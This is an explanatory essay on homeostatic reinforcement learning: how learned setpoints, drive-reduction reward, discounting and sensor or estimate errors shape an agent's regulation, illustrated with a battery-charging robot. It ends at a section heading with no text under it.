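# Do learned setpoints stay put when agents face novel environments?

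## What is a setpoint, and where in a learning agent does it sit?

A setpoint is the value near which a regulating system holds some quantity. A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on when the room falls below that temperature and off when it rises above it. Biologists use the same word for body temperature and blood sugar, and some machine learning researchers now train agents whose reward depends on keeping an internal quantity, such as stored energy, close to a chosen number. An agent trained in one environment may then have to work in another. Whether its setpoint stays the same there depends partly on what we count as the setpoint, because the number can be stored in more than one part of a learning agent.

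Suppose a small robot has an energy meter that should read about 100. Its battery can hold 150, but a charge far above 100 damages it, and a charge of zero stops the robot. The robot loses one unit a minute even when it stands still, and it can recharge at pads scattered around a building.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which includes where the robot stands, how much charge it has and which pads have power. The agent receives an observation of that state and picks an *action*, such as moving, docking or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the *reward*. The rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*, and training adjusts it to raise the total expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each step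 of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The battery counts as part of the environment here, even though it is inside the robot. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* treats the processes inside an animal's body the same way. The policy still needs the charge as an input. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a 2017 survey, makes this point about internal variables in general. In the robot's case, docking is the right action at a charge of 40 and the wrong one at 110, and a policy without access to the charge cannot treat the two cases differently.

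*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that in the standard theory, the designer chooses the reward. A designer who gave the robot one point per unit of charge taken in would reward it for docking at a charge of 110 as well as at 40. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead rewards the robot for getting closer to 100, an idea with a long history in physiology and psychology.

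### Homeostasis and Hull's drives

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926 for how a living body keeps its internal conditions fairly steady while its surroundings change. He thought of these conditions as staying within ranges. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, note that he chose the Greek word for "similar" over the one for "same", and gave normal body temperature as 36.3 to 37.3°C and normal blood sugar as 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. The idea of a single target value came from the cyberneticists, the mid-century theorists of feedback control, who took devices like the thermostat as their model.

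A thermostat has an identifiable part that stores its setting. Researchers have often failed to find such a part in animals, and some physiologists would drop the word "setpoint" altogether. Others, whom Bechtel and Bich quote, keep it as a construct that an observer infers from the value an animal defends. A setpoint in this second sense can be tested for, in robots as well as animals, by pushing the quantity away and seeing where it returns.

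Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, built a theory of learning on these ideas in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Hull defined a *need* as a shortage or excess relative to the optimum for survival. A need produces a *drive*, which energises behaviour. When an animal makes a response just before the need shrinks, it becomes more likely to repeat that response in the same circumstances. This theory, called drive-reduction theory, explains why a hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever keeps pressing it.

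Hull wavered over whether reinforcement depends on a drop in a need or a drop in the sensory signal that goes with it, such as hunger pangs. *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull* (Gondra, 2006) finds him choosing the need on page 71 of the book, the signal on page 80, and the need again on page 178. One difficulty with the need was timing, since food takes a while to digest. By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull had tied reinforcement to a fall in the "receptor discharge characteristic of a need", which is the signal. The choice hardly matters for an animal with healthy senses, but if a robot's charge meter is faulty, rewarding it for charge teaches something different from rewarding it for the meter reading.

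The modern version comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They write the internal state as H and the setpoint as H\*, define the drive D(H) as a number that grows with the distance between them, and define reward as the reduction in drive. Charging from 60 to 70 therefore gives the robot a positive reward, and charging from 100 to 110 gives it a negative one. In their model the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach the setpoint once and then do nothing forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the internal state also change by itself. The robot's charge does this too, since it drains constantly, so the robot can never finish regulating.

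### Four places for a setpoint

The most obvious place for a setpoint is the **reward function**. The designer writes H\* = 100 into the formula for drive, and training changes the policy but not the formula. Keramati and Gutkin use this approach, and they list the fixed setpoint among the assumptions that later work might relax. Most homeostatic reinforcement learning has followed them, so most of these agents don't learn their setpoints.

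A second candidate is the **sensor** that reports the internal state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines the setpoint on interoception, the agent's reading of its own body, and defines reward as the *perceived* reduction in deviation. Laurencon and colleagues give the agent only the difference between its internal state and the setpoint, something like a hunger signal, without access to the current level or the ideal one. In either design, a calibration error acts like a change of target. If the meter reads 10 units low at every level, a robot that brings the reading to 100 will hold a true charge of 110, even though the setpoint in the designer's code is still 100.

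A **slower process** can also adjust the setpoint. Mammals with an infection defend a higher temperature for a while, and hibernating mammals defend a lower one. Physiologists use *allostasis* for regulation that shifts its targets ahead of demand, and Yoshida and colleagues mention a version of the homeostatic framework with a dynamically controlled setpoint. The robot might have a routine that raises H\* to 115 on evenings when the pads are about to lose power. If experience shapes that routine, the agent has a learned setpoint in the full sense. But the behaviour alone is weak evidence of such a routine, because a robot with H\* fixed at 100 could also learn to charge to 115 before a power cut, since a brief excess now spares it a long shortage later. Yoshida and colleagues note more generally that a fixed setpoint combined with predictive learning can look allostatic.

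The last candidate is the **behaviour of the trained policy**. The behavioural target is the level that the policy brings about in practice, whatever the designer wrote. (*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a similar term, "behavioral objective", for the goal that a trained policy appears to optimise.) People usually mean this level when they speak of a "learned setpoint", though no component has to store it. Suppose the robot's trained policy takes in, on average, 1 unit a minute when the charge is 100, plus 0.2 units a minute for each unit of shortfall. If the robot loses 1 unit a minute, its charge settles at 100. If cold weather doubles the loss to 2, intake matches loss only when the shortfall is 5, so the charge settles at 95. The reward function, sensor and policy have not changed, and none of them contains the number 95.

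Observing where an agent settles therefore does not reveal which of these places is responsible. For example, Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for tasty food, on top of the drive reduction. When the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and each helping adds K units, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, or as making the agent underestimate its internal state by the same amount. If a pad delivers 10 units per visit and carries a bonus of 40, the robot behaves as if its setpoint were 102, or as if its meter read 2 units too low.

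Telling these explanations apart requires an intervention. A voltmeter on the battery would show whether the meter is wrong. To test whether the bonus is the cause, we could switch to a pad with the same bonus but half the charge per visit. The apparent shift would double to 4 units if the bonus were the cause, but a setpoint that had really moved to 102 would stay there.

### Stability, drift, reinterpretation and lost competence

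*Stability* means that the true charge returns to about 100 after a disturbance. One can test this by draining 20 units from the battery and, on another day, adding 20, each time tracking the charge with the voltmeter because the robot's own meter may be wrong. A reading of 100 without a disturbance is weaker evidence, because the robot may not have gone anywhere yet.

*Drift* is a change over time in the setpoint or the behavioural target. The robot still corrects disturbances, but it returns to a level of 100 one week, 104 the next and 109 the week after. The cold-weather robot shows drift only in the behavioural target. When the building warms up again, its charge returns to 100 as fast as the pads allow. If a slow process had moved the target, or further training had changed the policy, the charge might take much longer to return to 100, or might not return at all.

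In *reinterpretation* the setpoint is unchanged, but the agent regulates something other than the intended variable. We can detect this when another quantity holds steady and the intended one doesn't stay at the setpoint, as when the meter returns to 100 after every disturbance while the voltmeter settles at 80. The agent may also regulate something other than a sensor reading, such as the time it spends docked. In a building where every pad works, a robot can keep its charge near 100 by docking for a fixed share of each hour. If one pad loses power, a robot that regulates docking time will still stay there for its usual time and leave with less charge than it had on arrival.

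In a *loss of competence*, the robot's charge wanders or runs down, the robot bumps into furniture or misses the pads, and no one can find a quantity that returns to its earlier value after a disturbance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because better prediction of how the building works would help a robot that has lost competence, but it would help a robot with the wrong target reach that target more reliably.

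An observer cannot decide between these diagnoses from a low charge alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If the new building has no working pads, a flat battery gives no evidence about the robot's target. So the observer should first confirm that a charge of 100 is attainable there and that the robot can still find a pad and dock.

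### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The label covers very different events, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by which part of the interaction has changed. Four of their kinds matter most for the robot:

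- **Starting state.** Every training run began with a charge between 80 and 120, and now the robot wakes up at 15.
- **Dynamics.** The same action has a different result: cold weather doubles the loss of charge, or a new pad delivers half as much.
- **Observation.** The same charge produces a different reading, because the meter has aged and shows 10 units too few.
- **Reward.** The designer changes H\* from 100 to 80.

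Their fifth kind is a change in how the policy runs, for instance on hardware with lower numerical precision.

An agent's robustness to one kind of shift is poor evidence of its robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate benchmark results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that scored 5,751 without noise. Random noise on its actions cut the score to 3,790, while noise of the same nominal size on its observations cut it to 901. Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal noise settings are not necessarily equally severe, and HalfCheetah has no setpoint. Still, a homeostatic agent depends on a reading of its own body at every step, and none of the selected robustness studies they mapped tested a change in the observation mechanism.

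The effect of a shift also depends on whether the agent is still learning. A *frozen policy* has stopped learning by the time it meets the new conditions. It can still react, so a frozen robot at 15 may well head for a pad, but it reacts by the old rule. Fixed parameters alone do not make a policy frozen in this sense. Wibowo and colleagues also count it as adaptation when a method adapts through a memory of recent interaction without changing the network's parameters.

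The effect of changing the setpoint H\* in the reward after training depends on what the robot observes. Reward no longer affects a frozen policy, so a robot that observes its raw charge will keep holding 100 after the designer changes H\* to 80, and will score worse. A robot that follows the design of Laurencon and colleagues observes the difference between its charge and the setpoint, so changing H\* changes its input. The same frozen policy should then bring the charge down towards 80, provided it can handle the new charge levels.

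When an agent keeps learning, its first response to a shift can be misleading about its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the rats learned to warm up at the cue. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose significantly above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's model produces the same overshoot with a fixed setpoint, though an observer who saw only that day might conclude that the setpoint had risen. After four sessions without alcohol, the rats' warming response had weakened. A frozen policy that had learned the same response would keep overshooting at every cue.

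## How does drive reduction turn a setpoint into behaviour?

A robot with the setpoint H\* = 100 in its code still has to learn to look for a charging pad. The drive function turns each internal state into a number, the robot receives a reward whenever that number falls, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. The shape of the drive function therefore affects how much reward a given charge brings, which of two needs the robot meets first and how it treats risk.

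### From setpoint to reward

The robot may have more than one need, so suppose it also carries a coolant tank with a setpoint of its own. Keramati and Gutkin write the internal state H as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, and the setpoint H\* as a list of ideal values. To find the drive, take the size of each deviation, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root:

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

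An action has an outcome K, which lists the amounts it adds to each level. The reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With m = n = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the setpoint. With n = 4 and m = 2, a robot with a single need that is x units short has a drive of x². Suppose this robot's charge is 4 units short and its coolant is full. One unit of charge cuts the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. Four properties follow, and Keramati and Gutkin match each of them to the behaviour of animals:

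- **Reward grows with the dose.** Two units of charge cut the drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12.
- **Reward grows with deprivation.** If the robot is only 2 units short, one unit of charge earns 3 instead of 7.
- **Reward falls when an unrelated need grows.** If the coolant is 4 units short as well, the same unit of charge cuts the drive from 22.63 to 18.36 and earns only 4.27.
- **Reward is concave in the dose.** The first unit of charge earns 7 and the second adds only 5.

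The first two agree with experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each food pellet than for the last. Rats keep pressing for longer when the pellets are bigger or the rats are hungrier. For the third, Keramati and Gutkin point to animals that lose interest in sex when hungry.

A little calculus shows which exponents produce these properties. Let x be the shortfall in the need that the outcome serves, and let S be the sum inside the root, so that D = S^(1/m). The slope of the drive with respect to x is

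(n/m) · x^(n−1) · S^(1/m − 1)

The slope is positive, so a larger dose lowers the drive further and earns more reward, as long as the level stays below the setpoint. The deprivation effect and the concavity both require the slope to get steeper as x grows. With a single need, the drive is x^(n/m), which gets steeper when n > m, and this still holds when there are other needs. The effect of unrelated needs requires m > 1, which makes the exponent on S negative. A larger S then flattens the slope, so the same unit of charge lowers the drive less. The full condition is n > m > 1.

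The papers print the formulas inconsistently. The 2014 paper gives the condition as n > m > 1, but its formula for unrelated needs has the wrong sign, although the surrounding text correctly describes an inhibitory effect. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin's original 2011 statement, has the right sign but gives the condition as m > n > 2. That would reverse the effect of deprivation. With n = 3 and m = 4, a unit of charge is worth 1 to a robot one unit short and about 0.55 to one four units short. Yoshida and colleagues write m > n > 1, but they put m inside the sum, so they probably mean the same as the 2014 paper.

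### Overshooting and risk

The drive is symmetric around the setpoint, so reward grows with the size of the charge only until the robot reaches the setpoint. For the robot that is 4 units short, a charge of 4 gives a reward of 16, a charge of 6 gives 12, a charge of 8 gives 0 and a charge of 10 gives −20. Older models calculated reward by multiplying the size of an outcome by the size of the need. Keramati and Gutkin show that this approximates drive reduction for small outcomes. But reward in a multiplicative model has no peak, so a charge of 8 would be worth twice as much as a charge of 4.

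Unrelated needs have the opposite effect above the setpoint. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) derive that, when drive is the straight-line distance from the setpoint, another unmet need reduces the punishment for excess. For example, a robot that is short of coolant is punished less for overcharging than one with a full coolant tank.

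A symmetric drive also rewards the robot for getting rid of surplus charge. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes this from reducing only unmet need, on the grounds that a sated animal would not deliberately make itself hungry again. The choice makes little difference for a robot that constantly loses charge, because any surplus soon disappears.

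Concavity makes the agent risk-averse. Suppose one pad always delivers 2 units and another delivers either nothing or 4 units, with equal probability. Both deliver the same charge on average, but a robot that is 4 units short gets a reward of 12 at the reliable pad and an average of 8 at the unreliable one. If its drive were the plain distance from the setpoint, both pads would give an average reward of 2 and the robot would have no preference.

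Keramati and Gutkin simulated a choice of this kind between two compartments. Both supplied, on average, exactly the energy the agent used, but one was less predictable. The agent started at its setpoint and learned to prefer the more predictable compartment, because frequent small deviations carried a smaller penalty than rare large ones. The same risk aversion can favour building up a reserve when supplies are uncertain.

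### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

The rewards described so far are for single actions, but a reinforcement learning agent maximises a discounted total of rewards. Maximising drive reduction in this way might not keep the agent near its setpoint. Perhaps it could run its battery down to earn the reward for recharging.

Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drive after each step D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, then D₂ − D₃. The discounted total is

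(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after D₀ appears twice in this sum. D₁ appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, which together make −(1 − γ). D₂ appears with −γ and γ², which make −γ(1 − γ). Collecting all the terms in this way gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, because that is where it starts, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. So the policy that maximises the total reward also minimises the discounted deviation, which is the sum in the second bracket. When outcomes are uncertain, the same holds for the averages. The robot gains nothing by running the battery down on purpose, because the penalty for discharging comes first and the later reward for recharging is discounted more.

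Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. A robot that constantly loses charge has no such end point, but Laurencon and colleagues prove a continuous-time version for an agent that regulates indefinitely, provided its internal state stays within bounds.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the exact sum of drive-reduction reward for an episode that stops after finitely many steps. An extra term subtracts the final drive, weighted as if the agent stayed at that level forever. Since every subtracted term is zero or positive, no policy can earn more drive-reduction reward in an episode than the drive it started with.

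The effect of delay can be illustrated with an agent that is 4 units short of its setpoint and can gain 1 unit a step. Its drive is simply its distance from the setpoint. It has no losses and stops when it reaches the setpoint.

| | Drive after each step | Total reward at γ = 0.9 | Total reward at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3.439 | 4 |
| Waits one step | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3.095 | 4 |

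The formula gives the same totals. For the agent that starts at once, the discounted deviation is 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61, so the reward is 4 − 0.1 × 5.61 = 3.439. Waiting raises the discounted deviation to 9.049, which lowers the reward to 3.095.

### What discounting contributes

At γ = 1 the intermediate drives cancel, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The agent earns 4 whether it charges now or a thousand steps later, even if the battery runs almost flat in between. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk between two fixed points, where height represents drive. Any extra climb is offset by an equal descent, so the walker's total depends only on the two end points. Discounting makes it best to go down early and stay in the valley for as long as possible.

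Drive reduction leads to a testable prediction about the order in which an animal prefers gains and losses. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of its setpoint and two events are coming, one that adds 3 units and one that removes 3. If drive is the plain distance from the setpoint and γ = 0.9, taking the gain first gives a total discounted reward of 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, and taking the loss first gives −0.3. An animal in this position that discounts the future should choose the gain first, even though it ends up in the same state either way.

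Engineers often set γ close to 1 so that an agent takes distant consequences into account, but this also shrinks the penalty for lingering away from the setpoint, which is proportional to 1 − γ. In the charging example, the penalty for waiting one step is 0.344 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.039 at γ = 0.99. The best policy is still to start charging at once, but noise in the learning process can probably obscure the smaller difference more easily.

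A standard result about *potential-based reward shaping* gives another way to understand the role of γ. This technique adds extra feedback to a reward to speed up training. The designer assigns a score Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues note that the homeostatic reward is related to shaping, and the connection takes a few lines to derive.

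Start with a reward that simply penalises deviation, by charging the agent (1 − γ) times its drive after each step. Then add shaping with Φ = −D, so that low drive scores well. For a step from drive D₀ to drive D₁, the two parts are

−(1 − γ)D₁ + (D₀ − γD₁) = D₀ − D₁

which is the drive-reduction reward. At γ = 0.9, a step from a drive of 4 to a drive of 3 incurs a penalty of 0.3 and a shaping bonus of 1.3, for a total of 1. The penalty determines which policy is best, and the bonus gives the agent immediate credit for moving in the right direction. At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and only the shaping remains, so nothing is left in the reward to favour one path over another.

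*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* studies a more general problem, in which agents carry a running total, called a stock, and try to optimise some function of it. Converting such a problem into ordinary reinforcement learning requires a particular reward. For homeostatic regulation, this is the same reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2011.

### Acting before the need arises

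Because the agent minimises deviation over time, it may accept a deviation now to avoid a larger one later. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin work through the case of an animal at its normal temperature that receives a warning of cold. It can warm itself by k degrees straight away. One step later the cold lowers its temperature by l degrees, and one step after that its temperature returns to normal. Written as deviations from normal, the discounted reward comes to

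−(1 − γ)(D(k) + γD(l − k))

Suppose the cold will lower an animal's body temperature by 4 degrees, the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Doing nothing gives a total discounted reward of −1.44. Warming up by the full 4 degrees beforehand gives −1.6, because the deviation is just as large but comes earlier. Warming up by 2 degrees gives −0.76, because it splits the deviation into two of 2 degrees each. The optimum is about 1.9 degrees, and it approaches half of the expected drop as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 every response gives a total reward of zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

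If the drive were the plain distance from the setpoint, splitting the deviation would not help, and the best response would be to wait for the cold. The half-drop result therefore also holds only if n > m, which is further evidence that the condition printed in 2011 is a slip.

The 2014 paper uses this to simulate the alcohol experiment with rats. On each trial a cue appears, and the agent either starts a warming response or does nothing. An hour later the simulated alcohol lowers its temperature. The value of each choice is the discounted drive reduction over the next 24 hours. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, the warming response becomes more common with practice and the drop in temperature shrinks. If the cue then appears without the alcohol, the response pushes the temperature above the setpoint, as it did in the rats.

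Yoshida and colleagues show a similar simulation in which a bell signals that cold is coming. The trained agent shivers when it hears the bell but not during the quiet periods before it, and its average temperature stays close to the ideal value. They also describe anticipation without an external cue. A rise in temperature may help clear an infection and so return another variable, the level of immune signals, to normal. An agent that regulates both variables would run a temporary fever to reduce the total deviation, without any change in its setpoint.

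Learned expectations can also produce a temporary surge in consumption. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent with a constant setpoint that received 1 gram of a substance per lever press for an hour and then only 0.125 grams. After the change, the agent waited its usual interval before pressing because it still expected a full gram. When that press delivered too little, the agent pressed rapidly until it reached the setpoint, then settled into a steady rate that was lower than the burst but higher than before the change. A simple feedback controller, which responds whenever the level falls below a threshold, moves directly from the old rate to the new one.

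### Staying away from extremes

Keramati and Gutkin argue that drive reduction avoids most of the danger of learning by trial and error, because it punishes every step away from the setpoint, including the small early ones. An agent punished only at extreme internal states would have to reach one to learn that it is bad, and an animal whose body temperature passes 45°C will die before it can use what it learned.

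One simulation tested the idea with an agent that knew nothing at the start. Its setpoint was 0 and its internal state began at 30. On each trial it could raise or lower that state by one unit. At first it moved at random. Random choice rarely produces a long run in one direction, since the probability of z identical steps in a row is 1 in 2^z, so the agent soon turned back and revisited states it already knew. There it was less likely to repeat a step that had been punished. Over a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. In a separate simulation of 100,000 agents, each running for 1,500 trials from the same starting point, the average internal state converged to the setpoint and the largest deviation of any agent was 61.

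These figures come from the simulations and are not a guaranteed limit. If a deviation of 50 were fatal, the single agent would have survived, but at least one of the 100,000 would have died. The agents also moved one unit at a time, and nothing in their environment moved them. A robot whose battery can suddenly lose 40 units doesn't have the same opportunity to turn back.

Keramati and Gutkin found a similar boundary with γ = 0, where the agent considers only the next reward, and with γ = 1, where the equivalence proof fails, so the result does not come from that proof either. They attribute the boundary to how the agent learns, step by step, from states it has already visited.

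### From the best policy to a trained one

The equivalence theorem shows that, for a given starting point, any policy that earns the most discounted drive reduction also has the lowest discounted deviation from the setpoint. It assumes that the drive function stays fixed, that the agent reads its internal state correctly, and that it correctly judges how each outcome will affect that state. Animals have to estimate this effect from taste and smell. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't establish whether a particular training run will find one, or what an imperfectly trained policy will do in states it never visited.

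The agent in the extreme-avoidance simulation shows how a learned policy can differ from the optimal one. It stores a separate value for each action in each internal state, and all of these values start at zero. Suppose we freeze its policy after the million trials and set its internal state to 70. Learning kept the agent away from extremes, so it has never been in this state and hasn't learned how to return from it. Its values for moving up and moving down are still equal, so it will choose between them at random, even though the setpoint in its reward function is still 0 and the optimal action is to move down. A neural network would generalise from nearby states instead of choosing at random, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would generalise correctly.

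Training on every combination of internal and external states would close the gap in principle. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin say that this approach guarantees convergence to the optimal policy in theory, but that the number of combinations makes learning practically impossible. They go on to compare two kinds of learner that have to cope with an unfamiliar internal state:

- A **model-based** learner predicts what each action will bring about and can recalculate how much the outcome would reduce its current drive. If its predictions are accurate, it can act well in an internal state that it has never experienced.
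- A **model-free** learner stores only the value of each action and not the outcome that gave the action its value. When the robot runs short of coolant for the first time, such a learner can't tell that the values of coolant-seeking actions should rise.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest a crude remedy for the model-free learner: multiplying all the stored values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. A thirsty animal would then search harder for food as well as for water. They show that this scaling is exactly right only when all the deviations have grown or shrunk in the same proportion, so it fails when the balance between needs changes.

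Even in familiar conditions, an agent may need a lot of training before its behaviour reflects its setpoints. Laurencon and colleagues placed an agent in a square area with two resources, whose setpoints were 1 and 2. While it explored, its levels of both fell to zero and below. After 6,000 iterations it was only beginning to reach one setpoint, and it started to approach the other by about 8,000. The drive function did not change during training, so someone who tested the agent at 6,000 iterations could have mistaken unfinished learning for a neglected setpoint.

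Metoyer found that more training does not always solve the problem. Agents in a grid world called DoorKey had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which they received a task reward. Each agent also had three growing needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors, and earned drive-reduction reward for relieving them. Some agents had an additional action that reset all three needs to zero.

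Each episode started with a drive of 0.75, so an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, however often it pressed the reset. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts and found that each had a route to the goal that earned more. The optimal policy for an agent that can see the whole grid therefore completes the task and uses the reset only briefly, if at all.

The trained agents didn't find that policy. With the reset action available, only 2 of 80 training runs learned to reach the goal reliably, compared with 71 of 80 runs from the same random seeds without it. The agents' limited view of the grid doesn't by itself explain the failures, because the successful agents also saw only part of it. An agent with the reset could have copied their behaviour by never using it, but its choices were still close to random after two million training steps.

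## What happens when the agent misreads its internal state?

Because digestion is slow, an animal that earned no reward until its drive fell would struggle to connect the reward with the mouthful that produced it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use a forecast instead. The taste and smell of an outcome give an estimate, K̂, of what it will add to the internal state, and the reward is the drive reduction that this estimate implies:

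r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The internal state still changes by the true amount, K. If a robot expected 10 units of charge from a pad and got 3, it would earn the reward for 10 units.

Keramati and Gutkin warn that earning reward is equivalent to staying near the setpoint only while K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K. To see how much damage a bias can do, we can split the reward in two:

D(H) − D(H + K̂) = [D(H) − D(H + K)] + [D(H + K) − D(H + K̂)]

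The first bracket is the true drive reduction and the second is the error. In the discounted total, the true drive reductions penalise deviation with a weight of only 1 − γ, as derived earlier, but the errors count in full. At γ = 0.99, one unit of error therefore counts as much as a hundred units of deviation.

An estimate that is right on average can still distort choices if the drive is curved. Suppose the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, and the robot's estimates of a 10-unit pad's output average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. A robot that is 10 units short should earn a reward of 100 at this pad, but it earns only 84 on average because the variance of its estimates, 16, adds to the expected drive after charging. The robot would prefer another 10-unit pad whose output it could estimate more precisely.

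### A wrong meter, a wrong portion and a dead pad

A constant meter error acts like a change of target. If the meter reads b units too high, the robot gets the same reward as it would with an accurate meter and a setpoint of 100 − b, and its true charge settles there. The equivalence result still applies, but to the wrong target, and further training only makes the robot better at holding it. A large enough offset also removes satiation. If the meter reads 60 units too low, the robot needs a true charge of 160 to reach its setpoint, but its battery holds only 150. The reading never gets above 90, so the robot stays on the pad.

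Now suppose the meter is accurate but the robot misjudges how much charge a pad delivers. If it decides one portion at a time, it should take a portion only when its shortfall is more than half the *estimated* portion. If portions are 10 units and the robot estimates them correctly, it charges whenever it is more than 5 units short and ends up within 5 units of the setpoint. If it estimates 4, it keeps charging until it is at most 2 units short, and can end up almost 8 units over. If it estimates 16, it can stop as much as 8 units short. The stopping point shifts by half the error in the estimate, so it usually stays within about a portion of the setpoint. The errors don't accumulate, because the robot checks its true charge before each decision.

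An error of the same kind does much more harm when the true portion is zero. Suppose a pad has lost power but looks normal, and the robot still expects 10 units from it. At a charge of 60, with a squared drive, a visit gives a reward of 1,600 − 900 = 700. The charge hasn't risen, so the next visit is at least as rewarding. By the time the battery has drained to 40, the reward is 1,100. A hungry animal eating a sweet food with no calories is in the same position if it bases its estimate on taste alone. The food stays rewarding because the deficit never closes, and the total reward can exceed the starting drive, which it couldn't do if the estimates were correct.

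Such a robot might even choose a dead pad over a working one. We can ignore the drain and define the drive as the distance from the setpoint. The robot is 40 units short. It can get all 40 at once from a working pad, for a reward of 40, or return forever to a dead pad from which it expects 1 unit a visit. At γ = 0.9, the dead pad's expected discounted reward is 10, so the robot chooses the working pad. At γ = 0.99, that reward is 100, so the robot chooses the dead pad and stays 40 units short.

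In all three cases H\* is still 100 in the reward function. An observer who inferred the setpoint from the robot's behaviour would get 100 − b in the first case and close to 100 in the second. In the third, the robot doesn't settle at any level.

### Water by mouth and water by tube

In an experiment published in 1969, D. McFarland separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water to drink. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water instead. One group still drank the water, while the other received the same amount directly into the stomach through a surgical opening called a fistula.

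Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The group that drank its water switched to the yellow key, pecked faster for a while and then slowed down as its thirst went away. The fistula group never switched to the yellow key, although it delivered the water they needed. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce both patterns by setting K̂ to the true amount for water in the mouth and to zero for water through the fistula. This assumption is enough to explain the results, but the simulation doesn't test it, because they set the zero by hand. The same assumption would explain why food injected into a vein doesn't work as a reward, which was a problem for Hull's theory.

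McFarland also varied how much of the water went by each route, and the animals always stopped after the same total amount. In the model, an agent that gets half of each portion by mouth comes to expect half a unit per peck, so it responds more slowly, but it still stops when its true internal state reaches the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin conclude from this that reward depends on the taste of water, while satiation depends on the water's effect after swallowing.

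*A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung et al., 2026) complicates the second half of that conclusion. The study used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body doesn't absorb the water. Sham drinking suppressed thirst and quickly quieted the neurons that promote it, in proportion to the amount drunk, and the effect lasted for tens of minutes. Licking or swallowing alone didn't produce the effect; water had to pass through the mouth. The effect faded with repeated sham drinking, so Liu and colleagues interpret it as a learned prediction of the body's future state.

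If they are right, an animal's reading of its own thirst is partly a forecast, at least for a while. McFarland's result can still hold over a whole session, because thirst ultimately depends on the water absorbed. Such a forecast is also useful. Suppose a robot charges at 10 units a minute but its meter lags by five minutes. When the meter reaches 100, the true charge is already 150. To stop in time, the robot has to count charge that the meter doesn't show yet.

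### Sweeteners, rich food and salt

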